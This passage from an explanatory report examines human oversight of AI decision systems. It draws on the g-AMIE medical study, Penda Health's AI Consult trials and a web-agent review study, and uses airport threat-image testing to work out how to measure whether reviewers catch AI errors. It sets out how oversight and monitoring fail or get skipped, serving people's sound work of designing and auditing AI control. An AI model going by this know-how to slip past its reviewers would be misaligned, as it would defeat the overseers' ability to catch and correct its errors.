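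Google tested an elaborate form of the AI-first layout with AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which interviews a patient by text but leaves all individual advice to a physician. Individual advice means a diagnosis of the patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a test, a medicine or a change of diet.

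g-AMIE uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash in several roles. A dialogue agent takes a general history, drafts a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation, invites the patient to correct the summary, and tells them that a physician will review the case. The patient doesn't see the list of diagnoses.

A second agent, the guardrail, screens every reply before it reaches the patient. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The researchers gave it a detailed definition of such advice and 11 labelled examples, then tested it on earlier conversations that medical students had labelled. Its accuracy was about 96%, measured against the labels of the two students who agreed with each other most. All three students agreed on only 80% of the replies, so what counts as individual advice is partly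 a matter of opinion.

When the conversation ends, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses) and Plan (next steps). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and what to do.

The physician reviews all this later on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The patient's main complaint is at the top, the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

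To test this workflow, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case by text once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the drafts in the cockpit without knowing who had produced them, and 19 others rated the results.

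| Who interviewed the patient | Gave no individual advice | Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | Leading diagnosis was right | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 93.3% | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 71.7% | 80.0% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 16.7% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case (64%, against 40% and 52% for the two human groups). The raters gave a favourable verdict on the overall result, including the reviewer's edits and decision, in 68% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35% for the early-career physicians and 43% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

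Raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. This fits the earlier condition for useful review, which is harder to meet when the AI is accurate. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the result may partly be regression to the mean, and that the reviewers, who had no training in the task, may have edited for other readers, such as billing staff. The reviewers did improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations, and they reliably corrected its made-up details.

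Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. Within the g-AMIE study, the system's cases took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding.

The human clinicians were working under an unfamiliar rule, by text, with actors, so the table is a poor guide to how well they work in a clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Every reviewer started from a finished draft, so nobody knows whether they would have done better by reading the transcript first. Researchers could test this with the same screen by hiding the assessment until the physician has typed a diagnosis.

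### Penda Health: the AI checks a clinician's work

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work by reading their notes during the visit and looking for mistakes. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built the tool and what happened when half the clinicians got access.

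An early version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The later version runs OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave their decision unchanged.

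Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A check on a person's work therefore has to arrive after they have decided but before they have committed themselves. Clinicians also used to wait in case a warning was coming, until Penda added the green tick.

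Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to AI Consult in early 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

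The physicians who rated visits for errors applied a demanding standard and relied on the notes alone. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which could make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis.

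Installing the tool had little effect on its own. In the first month, clinicians who saw its red warnings left problems unresolved in almost as many visits as colleagues for whom it ran silently, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could be chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% for colleagues who didn't see the warnings.

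Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later, larger test of patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that don't go away.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
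|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Median visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. The adjustment matters because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and under 9% of those in the other. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures without explaining that it appears only after adjustment.

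When clinicians had the tool, their notes were again better, and an expert panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment appropriate. But the trial found no improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would require about 139,000 participants, roughly 14 times as many as took part.

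Penda's results are the best evidence here that people work more carefully when AI checks their work, but they don't show that patients recover more often. This arrangement also doesn't reduce the staff needed, because a person still handles every case. An insurer could use it for claims that adjusters already decide, but it wouldn't let three adjusters handle a thousand claims.

### Evidence and explanations on the screen

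A reviewer can find an error only if the screen shows something that could contradict the AI. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Omissions like this are a good reason to put the transcript within easy reach, as all ten physicians who helped design the cockpit wanted.

Explanations help when they lead reviewers to evidence they can check for themselves. Explanations that only support the AI's answer are more likely to increase reliance on it, as GPT-4's written reasons did for the people screening health proposals. For example, an adjuster who is told only "The policy excludes this treatment" is expected to trust the model. With a link to the relevant clause, the adjuster can check whether the exclusion has an exception.

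Even links to evidence may not be enough for reviewers to catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web to carry out tasks and records its actions as text and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company first tried it on tasks such as working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Even with a person overseeing the agent, ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer.

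The researchers then compared different summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks weren't evenly balanced between the two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent misreads one page.

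For the final experiment, the researchers built a display that put the requirements and assumptions beside the full record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Another twelve people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
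| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People recognised errors about 40 seconds faster, but they made only two more correct judgements and became more confident in the errors they missed. All these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the confidence interval for the time saving includes zero.

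The display's design may explain the misplaced confidence. Its green ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. For a refused claim, the insurer could list the policy's requirements with empty boxes for the adjuster to fill in. The screen could also show what the model looked for and didn't find, which participants in the study wanted to know. A missing test result might mean that the patient never had the test, or that the hospital forgot to attach it.

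### How long there is

Suppose a company's AI system decides 3,000 cases a day and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing every case would take 200 hours a day, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of 25 people and leave no time for breaks, training or difficult cases. If each person spends six and a half hours a day reviewing, the company needs 31 reviewers.

If the company has only five reviewers, they can do 600 proper reviews in their combined 40 hours a day. The table shows some of the options, assuming that the AI gets 2% of cases wrong (60 a day), that reviewers catch 80% of errors in a proper review, and that routing can select a fifth of the cases containing half the errors.

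| Option | Time per reviewed case | Errors caught out of 60 a day | What happens to the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 reviewers check everything | 4 minutes | 48 | None left |
| 5 reviewers check everything | 48 seconds | Unknown | None left |
| 5 reviewers check 600 random cases | 4 minutes | About 10 | AI decides 2,400 alone |
| 5 reviewers check 600 routed cases | 4 minutes | 24 | AI decides 2,400 alone |
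| 5 reviewers check 500 routed and 100 random cases | 4 minutes | About 21 | AI decides 2,400 alone |

Reviewers who check every case would have to catch 40% of errors, at 48 seconds per case, to match the 24 errors caught through routing. Some errors are obvious enough to catch that quickly, but the company would need to measure whether reviewers reach that rate. Setting aside 100 reviews for random cases means catching about three fewer errors a day, but it lets reviewers check some of the cases the AI would otherwise decide alone.

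The company could instead hold every case until someone has reviewed it properly. The queue would then grow by 2,400 cases a day. After a five-day week, 12,000 cases would be waiting, enough to keep the five reviewers busy for another 20 working days. Holding cases makes sense only if the company also limits how many it accepts. It could, for example, launch with a few customers who together send 600 cases a day, and add more as it hires reviewers.

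A better screen saves much less reviewer time than the company needs. If reviews became 15% faster, roughly the improvement in the agent study, five people could check about 700 cases instead of 600. The company would still need more than 20 reviewers to check everything.

Checking every case quickly is also unpleasant. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors that fitted the AI's known weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops did not measure how many errors participants caught, but the participants' experiences suggest giving reviewers a narrower task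 than checking everything.

### What the reviewer may do

In the g-AMIE study, a reviewer could either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Physicians interviewed afterwards also wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or send an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might have decided differently with more options. The 93% approval rate therefore partly reflects the options reviewers had.

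An adjuster reviewing a proposed refusal needs at least the options to approve the refusal, pay the claim, request missing evidence, or pass the case to a specialist. The option to request evidence is easy to leave out because it delays the case and doesn't fit a yes-or-no model. Without that option, an adjuster who suspects that a hospital forgot to attach a test result must either refuse a claim that may be valid or pay one without proof. An adjuster who sees the same mistake in ten claims from one hospital should also be able to stop the rest of that batch.

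Approving the AI's recommendation should take about as much effort as overruling it, so the insurer could ask the adjuster for one sentence of evidence either way. The insurer also has to decide what happens when the adjuster runs out of time. For a refusal, the safer default is to hold the case until someone reviews it.

### After a disagreement

When a reviewer and an AI system disagree, the company can't assume the reviewer is right. Agweyu and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 red warnings from the Penda trial. The experts judged 92% of the warnings definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

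A company also can't treat agreement with the model as the goal. Penda told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues, and the number of unresolved warnings fell. This probably helped, because most of the advice was sound. But a clinician would also rise in the ranking by following one of the 4% of warnings that were wrong. Ranking adjusters by agreement with the model would be more dangerous at an insurer that saves money on refusals, because it would push them to approve refusals they doubt.

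It is fairer to give disputed cases to a second reviewer who sees the evidence but not who proposed which answer. The insurer then tells the first adjuster the result within days, while they still remember the case. Both reviewers may be wrong, but this gives adjusters some feedback before the actual outcome is known. The developers can also use the record of which answers the second reviewer chose to look for patterns in the model's errors.

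Second reviews take time from first ones. If five reviewers dispute 5% of their 600 daily cases and each dispute takes another ten minutes, they lose a total of five hours a day. That leaves time for 525 first reviews, so the company should account for this when deciding how many cases to send them.

The company also needs to record whether someone saw a warning, because otherwise it can't tell whether to fix the screen or retrain the person. During the first weeks at Penda, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings weren't reliably visible then and Penda had not yet begun to record acknowledgements.

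### Keeping reviewers in practice

All three layouts depend on reviewers who can still do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for concern. It examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work in the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after.

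The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (of 648) afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

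The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or include a comparison group of centres that never introduced it. Patients, workloads or the choice of which colonoscopies to do without AI could have changed at the same time. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would last. But the detection rate gave an early signal, while waiting for missed adenomas to become cancers might have taken years.

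Clinicians at Penda who saw AI Consult's warnings seemed to improve. The share of their visits in which the tool's first check raised a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who didn't see the warnings. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid problems before the tool flagged them. But some may have only learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings, and Penda didn't test how clinicians performed after the tool was taken away.

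The timing of the AI's input may explain part of the contrast. Penda's clinicians made a decision and then got a comment on it. The Polish doctors had software pointing out polyps as they looked, so they may have searched less carefully themselves. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but they support having reviewers form their own judgement on at least some cases.

The insurer can do this with the random re-reviews it already needs, by hiding the model's answer until the adjuster has decided. If the company with five reviewers uses a tenth of their time for such cases, at ten minutes each, then each day they complete 24 of them, or about five per person, and do 60 fewer ordinary reviews. A second reviewer has to check some of the answers, since practice without feedback may only reinforce bad habits. Reviewers could also spend part of each month on appeals, where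 they would see new evidence and learn what the original file left out.

None of these studies establishes how much practice is enough. The company can track each reviewer's unaided accuracy over time and increase the practice if accuracy falls. It should take the first measurement before the AI system goes live, because afterwards it can no longer find out how well its reviewers worked without the system.

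## Testing whether the review works

A hospital or regulator that wants to know whether a company's human review works can rarely watch it happen. The company may offer its override rate, since its software records every changed output anyway. But the same override rate can come from very different kinds of review. Suppose three insurers each process 10,000 claims, and reviewers at all three change 1% of the AI's decisions:

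| | AI's errors | Errors that reviewers correct | Correct decisions that they spoil | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent model, careful reviewers | 125 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 25 |
| Poor model, reviewers who rarely look | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 900 |
| Good model, reviewers who override at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 198 |

High agreement with an AI system is ambiguous. EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight cites an audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises the question of whether officers were using their own judgement. To answer that, the auditors would need to know what officers decide without the recommendation and how often they follow incorrect recommendations.

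The override rate becomes more useful once a company knows its reviewers' catch rate. With e for the AI's error rate, c for the catch rate and h for the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, as before:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × h

e = (override rate − h) / (c − h)

If reviewers never override a correct output and catch 80% of errors, a 1% override rate means the AI is wrong in 1.25% of cases. If they catch only 10% of errors, the same override rate means the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. The company therefore needs to measure the catch rate separately.

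### Seeded errors and airport test images

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors. An insurer could take an old refusal that it later found to be wrong, change the name and dates, and put it in an adjuster's queue with the model's original recommendation. The software records what the adjuster decides and removes the claim before any letter goes out.

Airports have long done something similar with *threat image projection*. Security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of these X-rays. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The system also notifies screeners who miss a test image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection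 Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether these tests measure how well screeners detect real threats. They analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, along with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

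Screeners who scored higher on the test images were also better at finding the real items in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds for each standard deviation in score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the test images. Test-image scores can therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. An insurer should expect results on its own seeded errors to somewhat overstate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

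### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the insurer's three adjusters review 100 proposed refusals a day, and the insurer adds three seeded errors to them. After about seven weeks, it has planted 100 errors, and the adjusters have caught 70. The standard error of that result is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The usual approximation, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, gives a 95% interval from 61% to 79%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for percentages, gives 60% to 78%. If the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 claims, the adjusters probably catch between 120 and 156 of them and miss between 44 and 80. To reduce the margin of error to plus or minus five percentage points, the insurer would need about 320 seeded errors.

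A regulator can still detect skipped oversight with a smaller sample. In the skipped version of the queue, adjusters with 86 seconds per claim caught about 12% of errors. Out of 20 seeded errors, they would catch two or three on average, while adjusters with an 80% catch rate would catch 16. The first group is very unlikely to catch more than ten, and the second is very unlikely to catch fewer than ten. Planting 20 errors is therefore enough to distinguish these two cases, but not to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 80%.

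Judging individual adjusters takes much longer. One who caught 23 of 33 seeded errors could have a true catch rate from 53% to 83%. Buser and colleagues studied this problem using *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences rather than luck. The screeners in their study needed about 100 test images each to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a rough first indication. Decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

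A standard formula, which fitted the airport data well, predicts what a longer test would achieve. If r is the reliability now and the test becomes k times longer:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 100 images give 0.7, 200 would give 0.82 and about 390 would give 0.9. An adjuster who sees one seeded error a day would need more than a year and a half to see 390, and by then the insurer may have changed the model. The airport's figures also depend on how much its screeners differed from one another, so an insurer would have to calculate its own. Until it has enough data, it can use seeded errors to test the workflow but has little basis for ranking its staff.

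Easy tests make it harder to tell reviewers apart. By the last six months of the airport data, screeners found so many of the test images that their scores bunched together near the top, and it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Reviewers can also achieve a high catch rate by overriding indiscriminately. An adjuster who pays every claim would catch every wrongly refused one. The airport data can't rule this out, because the system recorded only the total number of bags screeners rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or other items that broke the rules but weren't threats.

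An insurer could also plant correct refusals, but it would need a lot of them. If adjusters leave 100 correct refusals unchanged, they might still wrongly overturn up to 3% of correct refusals, by the rule of three. With an AI error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 70%, review reduces the number of errors only if adjusters wrongly overturn less than about 1.4%. Rechecking the adjusters' real overrides takes less work, since they include every correct decision the adjusters overturned.

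### Whether planted errors improve detection

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting some might improve detection as well as measure it. In an early test plan for US aviation authorities, Maguire and Dunn asked whether test images would improve and maintain screeners' ability to detect bombs.

The clearest evidence that planted test cases can help people find rare targets comes from the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked university students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always had a T and told students afterwards where it was, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed at around 1–2%. In a harder version with two possible targets, 32 students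 found 75.6% of the targets with the extra displays and 68.0% without them.

The benefit was limited to the kind of target that the researchers planted. In an experiment with 160 students, some looked for both T and O, but every planted target was the same letter. They got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in the harder version showed that students looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but didn't inspect more of the display, which may explain the result.

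If the insurer plants only forged invoices, its adjusters may therefore get better at spotting those but not at noticing a missing test result. The insurer should vary the errors it plants and add new kinds as it finds them through appeals and re-reviews.

Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. The improvement might therefore fade once the insurer stops planting errors, so a catch rate from a two-month test may not hold for the rest of the year. The effect could also be smaller in practice, because between 17% and 25% of the displays in these experiments were planted, compared with at most 4% of bags at airports.

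Evidence from real checkpoints is weaker. Screeners' scores on test images rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without test images. The EDPS presents threat image projection as a way to keep reviewers of automated decisions attentive, which is plausible, but this evidence does not establish it.

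The US experience shows that a company also has to collect and use its test results. According to HSToday, airports sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) incomplete test-image results in every year that auditors examined from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told TSA in 2016 to collect the full results and analyse them nationally. Good Morning America reported that TSA had failed to stop 95% of undercover teams' attempts to smuggle weapons or explosives through screening. These undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, so they don't measure how well screeners read X-ray images, but they do show that screening can perform badly even with a testing programme in place.

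### Two objections to seeded errors

The first objection is that reviewers will recognise the tests. Airport screeners sometimes do, because the image of a bomb added to an X-ray may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found such flaws in between about a sixth and a quarter of test images, depending on the study and the definition (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022; *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025).

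In the 2025 study, researchers showed 600 test images to 83 screeners to estimate how much this matters. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of test images instead of 11.7%. So recognition inflated the scores by only about one percentage point.

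A planted insurance claim might be easier to recognise than a planted bomb. An adjuster who looks up the claim number or phones the hospital may find no record of the patient. No study here measures how often that happens. The insurer could check by letting adjusters mark any claim they think is a test. If they mark planted claims much more often than ordinary ones, the measured catch rate overstates how well they catch real errors.

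The airport study also suggests how to make tests harder to spot. Only about 7% of the images of packed bags had flaws, compared with about 45% of the images of loose items in a tray. An error in a full medical record, with its usual clutter, should likewise stand out less than one in a short file written for the test.

The second objection is that seeded errors waste reviewers' time and make them feel spied on. Three seeded refusals a day, at 14 minutes each, take 42 minutes of the three adjusters' combined 24 hours, or about 3%. That seems a reasonable amount of time for the only quick measure of the catch rate. Resentment is a more serious problem if the insurer uses the results to punish people. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which is hard to defend when a few dozen tests can't distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. The insurer can reduce the problem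 by telling adjusters that tests exist, as the airport did, and reporting results only for the whole team.

The objection is stronger where there are few cases or a mistake with the test could hurt someone. A committee that reviews ten business loans a month would take years to see 100 seeded errors at any tolerable seeding rate. Planting a false scan in a real patient's record could cause the kind of harm that review is supposed to prevent, so a hospital should use a separate set of old cases with the identities removed.

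### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer

A committee with few cases can have a second person review some of them. EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which both decide without knowing what the other concluded. Parallel review is the better test, because a second reviewer who sees the AI's answer can make the same mistake for the same reason.

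Random re-review finds real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it needs a large sample when errors are rare. The insurer's adjusters see 2,000 proposed refusals in 20 working days. If 2% are wrong, adjusters who catch 80% of the 40 errors let eight through, and adjusters who catch 12% let 35 through. A second reviewer who rereads 200 of the approved refusals and finds every error among them will find 0.8 errors on average in the first case and 3.5 in the second. These numbers are close enough that one month's sample may not distinguish the two cases, whereas 20 seeded errors would.

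The sample has to include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the AI, unlike the second reviews in Utah's prescription pilot.

Two reviewers can also disagree without either making an error, because careful people can read the same file differently, as the physicians who rated Penda Health's visits did. The insurer can measure its baseline disagreement rate by having pairs of adjusters decide the same claims without AI. If they disagree on 6% of those claims, a 6% disagreement rate in re-review isn't evidence that the AI misled anyone. A third person can settle the disputed claims.

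EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after decisions take effect, so reviewers may find harm too late to prevent it. It adds that people whose cases aren't sampled benefit only if the company also fixes the cause. EDPS therefore suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the AI's confidence is low.

A company that samples some types of claims more heavily than others has to adjust for that when it reports an error rate. Suppose cancer claims are 5% of all claims but half of the sample. If 8% of the sampled cancer claims and 2% of the others are wrong, the error rate is 5% in the sample, but across all claims it is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.3%.

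### Time, escalations and appeals

An outsider who can't plant errors or pay for a second review can ask for records that the company probably already has. These records are better evidence that oversight was skipped than that review works.

The time spent on each case is useful only when compared with the time the case requires. An eight-page file with 300 words a page takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An adjuster who approved the refusal of that claim in 30 seconds can't have read the file. The doctors at the insurer Cigna who reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds per case couldn't have read one that long either. But a short review isn't always suspicious. The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study needed a median of 25 seconds to read a mammogram without AI prompts. The company should therefore time a few careful reviewers on typical cases to set a minimum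 review time.

Average review time can hide cases that were barely reviewed. If an adjuster approves half the claims in five seconds and spends 20 minutes on each of the rest, the average is about ten minutes. Two more revealing measures are the share of cases that a reviewer closed in less than the minimum time and the share in which the reviewer never opened the source documents. Neither can show that the reviewer was thinking about the case, because a file may be open on the screen while the reviewer is away.

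Escalations are cases that a reviewer passes to someone more senior or specialised. If specialists change the result in two of 200 escalated claims, they may be approving the AI's answer without checking it, or adjusters may be escalating easy cases to avoid responsibility. If specialists change 150 of the 200, adjusters may be escalating only the claims they are already sure about and letting doubtful refusals stand. The insurer can distinguish these explanations by planting errors in the specialists' queue too and re-reviewing some claims that adjusters didn't escalate.

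An effective way to escalate problems can make up for a reviewer's lack of authority. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64 Reddit discussions, mostly among nurses and other health workers. Several contributors described oversight that worked because they could escalate a problem, even though someone else had the final say. These anonymous accounts of contributors' own workplaces illustrate how escalation can help, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

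Appeals provide evidence from outside the company because the people affected by its decisions start them. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, ten people appeal, and eight of them win. The reversal rate is 80%, but the insurer knows only that eight refusals were wrong and two were right. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%. High reversal rates, which feature in disputes about US health insurers, are a good reason to investigate, but they do not measure the overall error rate. Reviewing a random sample of the 990 refusals that nobody appealed would narrow the range.

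Some appeals also succeed because the claimant sends new evidence. The insurer should record whether the original file already justified paying, because the adjuster missed something only if it did. Very few appeals can mean that people are satisfied, or that they don't know how to appeal. The EDPS recommends clear appeal procedures, feedback forms and anonymous ways to report errors. The forms and anonymous reports would also bring in complaints from people who don't want a formal dispute.

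### Four conditions for meaningful review

A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen offers a simple way to organise an outsider's questions. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises it, a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. Authority and the ability to intervene are easy to confuse. An adjuster may have the authority to pay a claim that the model refused, but be unable to intervene because the refusal letter has already gone out.

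The list overlaps with the four requirements for effective oversight described earlier, from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), but the list doesn't mention a reviewer's intentions. A bonus for closing claims quickly could defeat all four conditions, so the table below includes incentives under authority.

Atiku and colleagues build on the commentary and argue that one serious deficit alone can make oversight fail, and that a reviewer may be well equipped for one task and poorly equipped for another. An outsider should therefore ask about a particular review task, such as approving refusals of cancer treatment, rather than about the company's oversight in general. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* similarly argues that institutions should specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and authority, and how they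 document the review.

| Question | Evidence to request | Sign of designed oversight | Sign of skipped oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: can reviewers tell when the AI is wrong? | The review screen, training on the AI's known weaknesses, reviewers' accuracy without AI | They see the source records and know which errors are common | They see a score and a reason code |
| Time: can they read the file? | Time spent on each case, and how long careful reviewers need | Few approvals take less than the minimum reading time | Most approvals take seconds |
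| Authority: can they change the result without a penalty? | Override rules, targets, bonuses, and how often managers reverse overrides | Reviewers can change the result themselves, with about as much effort as approving it | Overrides need a manager's permission or count against a target |
| Ability to intervene: does a change take effect before harm? | Times of the AI's output, the review and the final decision, with examples of cases that reviewers stopped | The decision waits for the review | The decision goes out first |
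| Result: do they catch errors? | Results for seeded errors and rechecked overrides, with the number of cases | The company knows its catch rate and how uncertain it is | The company has only an override rate |

The table includes the last row in addition to the four conditions because meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee good review. In the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, wrong recommendations lowered the scores of physicians who had training, time and complete freedom to ignore the AI.

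Written reasons are weaker evidence that a review works than they might seem. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise AI recommendations, and they suggest asking people to justify important decisions in their own words. That may encourage reviewers to think, but Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can also justify a decision fluently with the AI's arguments.

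### What Article 14 and EDPS ask for

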